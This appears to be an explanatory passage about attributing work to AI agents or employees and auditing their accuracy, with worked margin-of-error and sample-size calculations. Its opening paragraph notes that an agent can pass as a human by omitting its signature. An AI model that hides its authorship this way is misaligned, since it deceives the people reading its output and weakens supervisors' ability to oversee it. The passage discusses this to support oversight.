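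Forgery is hard to prevent because the most useful way to deceive people is to omit the label. A signature stops a fraudster from passing as ChatGPT Agent, but an agent can still pass as a person by not signing. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tips come from agents and 30 of those carry a valid signature. Of the 970 unsigned tips, 70 still come from agents, so a missing signature lowers the chance that an agent wrote a tip only from 10% to about 7%. Within an institution, an employee can email an agent's text as their own, and the log will list a human author. Signatures and logs are therefore better evidence that an agent took part than that it didn't.

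### What an audit can detect

A supervisor who knows who wrote every answer still doesn't know how reliable the agent or the employees are. Suppose the shop's support manager has someone check 200 answers written by the agent and 200 written by employees, and 90% of the agent's answers are right, compared with 85% of the employees'. That difference doesn't by itself show that the agent is better.

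With accuracies p₁ and p₂ and n answers from each source, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For 200 answers each, this gives

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.065

The difference is 5 percentage points and the margin about 6.5, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 1.5 points in the employees' favour to 11.5 in the agent's. The manager therefore can't tell which source does better. With 1,000 answers from each source and the same percentages, the margin shrinks to about 2.9 points, and the plausible range becomes 2.1 to 7.9 points in the agent's favour.

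If each check takes five minutes, the smaller audit takes about 33 hours and the larger one 167. A manager who expects a gap of about five points could compromise on 700 answers each, which would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller audits can detect large differences, such as an agent that is wrong about half the exceptions to the refund policy.

The audit is less likely to detect a difference in accuracy if the record of who wrote each answer contains errors. If employees had pasted in the agent's text for half of the answers recorded as theirs, those answers would be right 87.5% of the time, midway between 85% and 90%. The apparent gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.5, and the manager would need about four times as many checks to detect it.

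The manager should also compare answers to the same kind of question. Taobao's agent took the standardised requests and left the rest to people, so an overall comparison would have favoured the agent. The manager should choose the answers at random, because complaints would reveal only the errors that customers noticed. The checkers shouldn't know whether a person or the AI wrote each answer, because doctors who knew which medical answers came from an AI rated them lower than doctors who didn't.

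Checking answers without recording their source has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agent and the employees each write half the answers, and the agent is right 90% of the time and the employees 85%. The manager sees only the overall accuracy of 87.5%. If an update cuts the agent's accuracy to 70%, the overall figure falls to 77.5%, and the manager knows that something has gone wrong but not whether to retrain the employees or withdraw the update. Supervisors therefore need both a record of the source, including the agent's version, and regular checks on a sample of outcomes. A warehouse employee who could see both would know that an agent wrote the note about the receipt and how often such notes are right.
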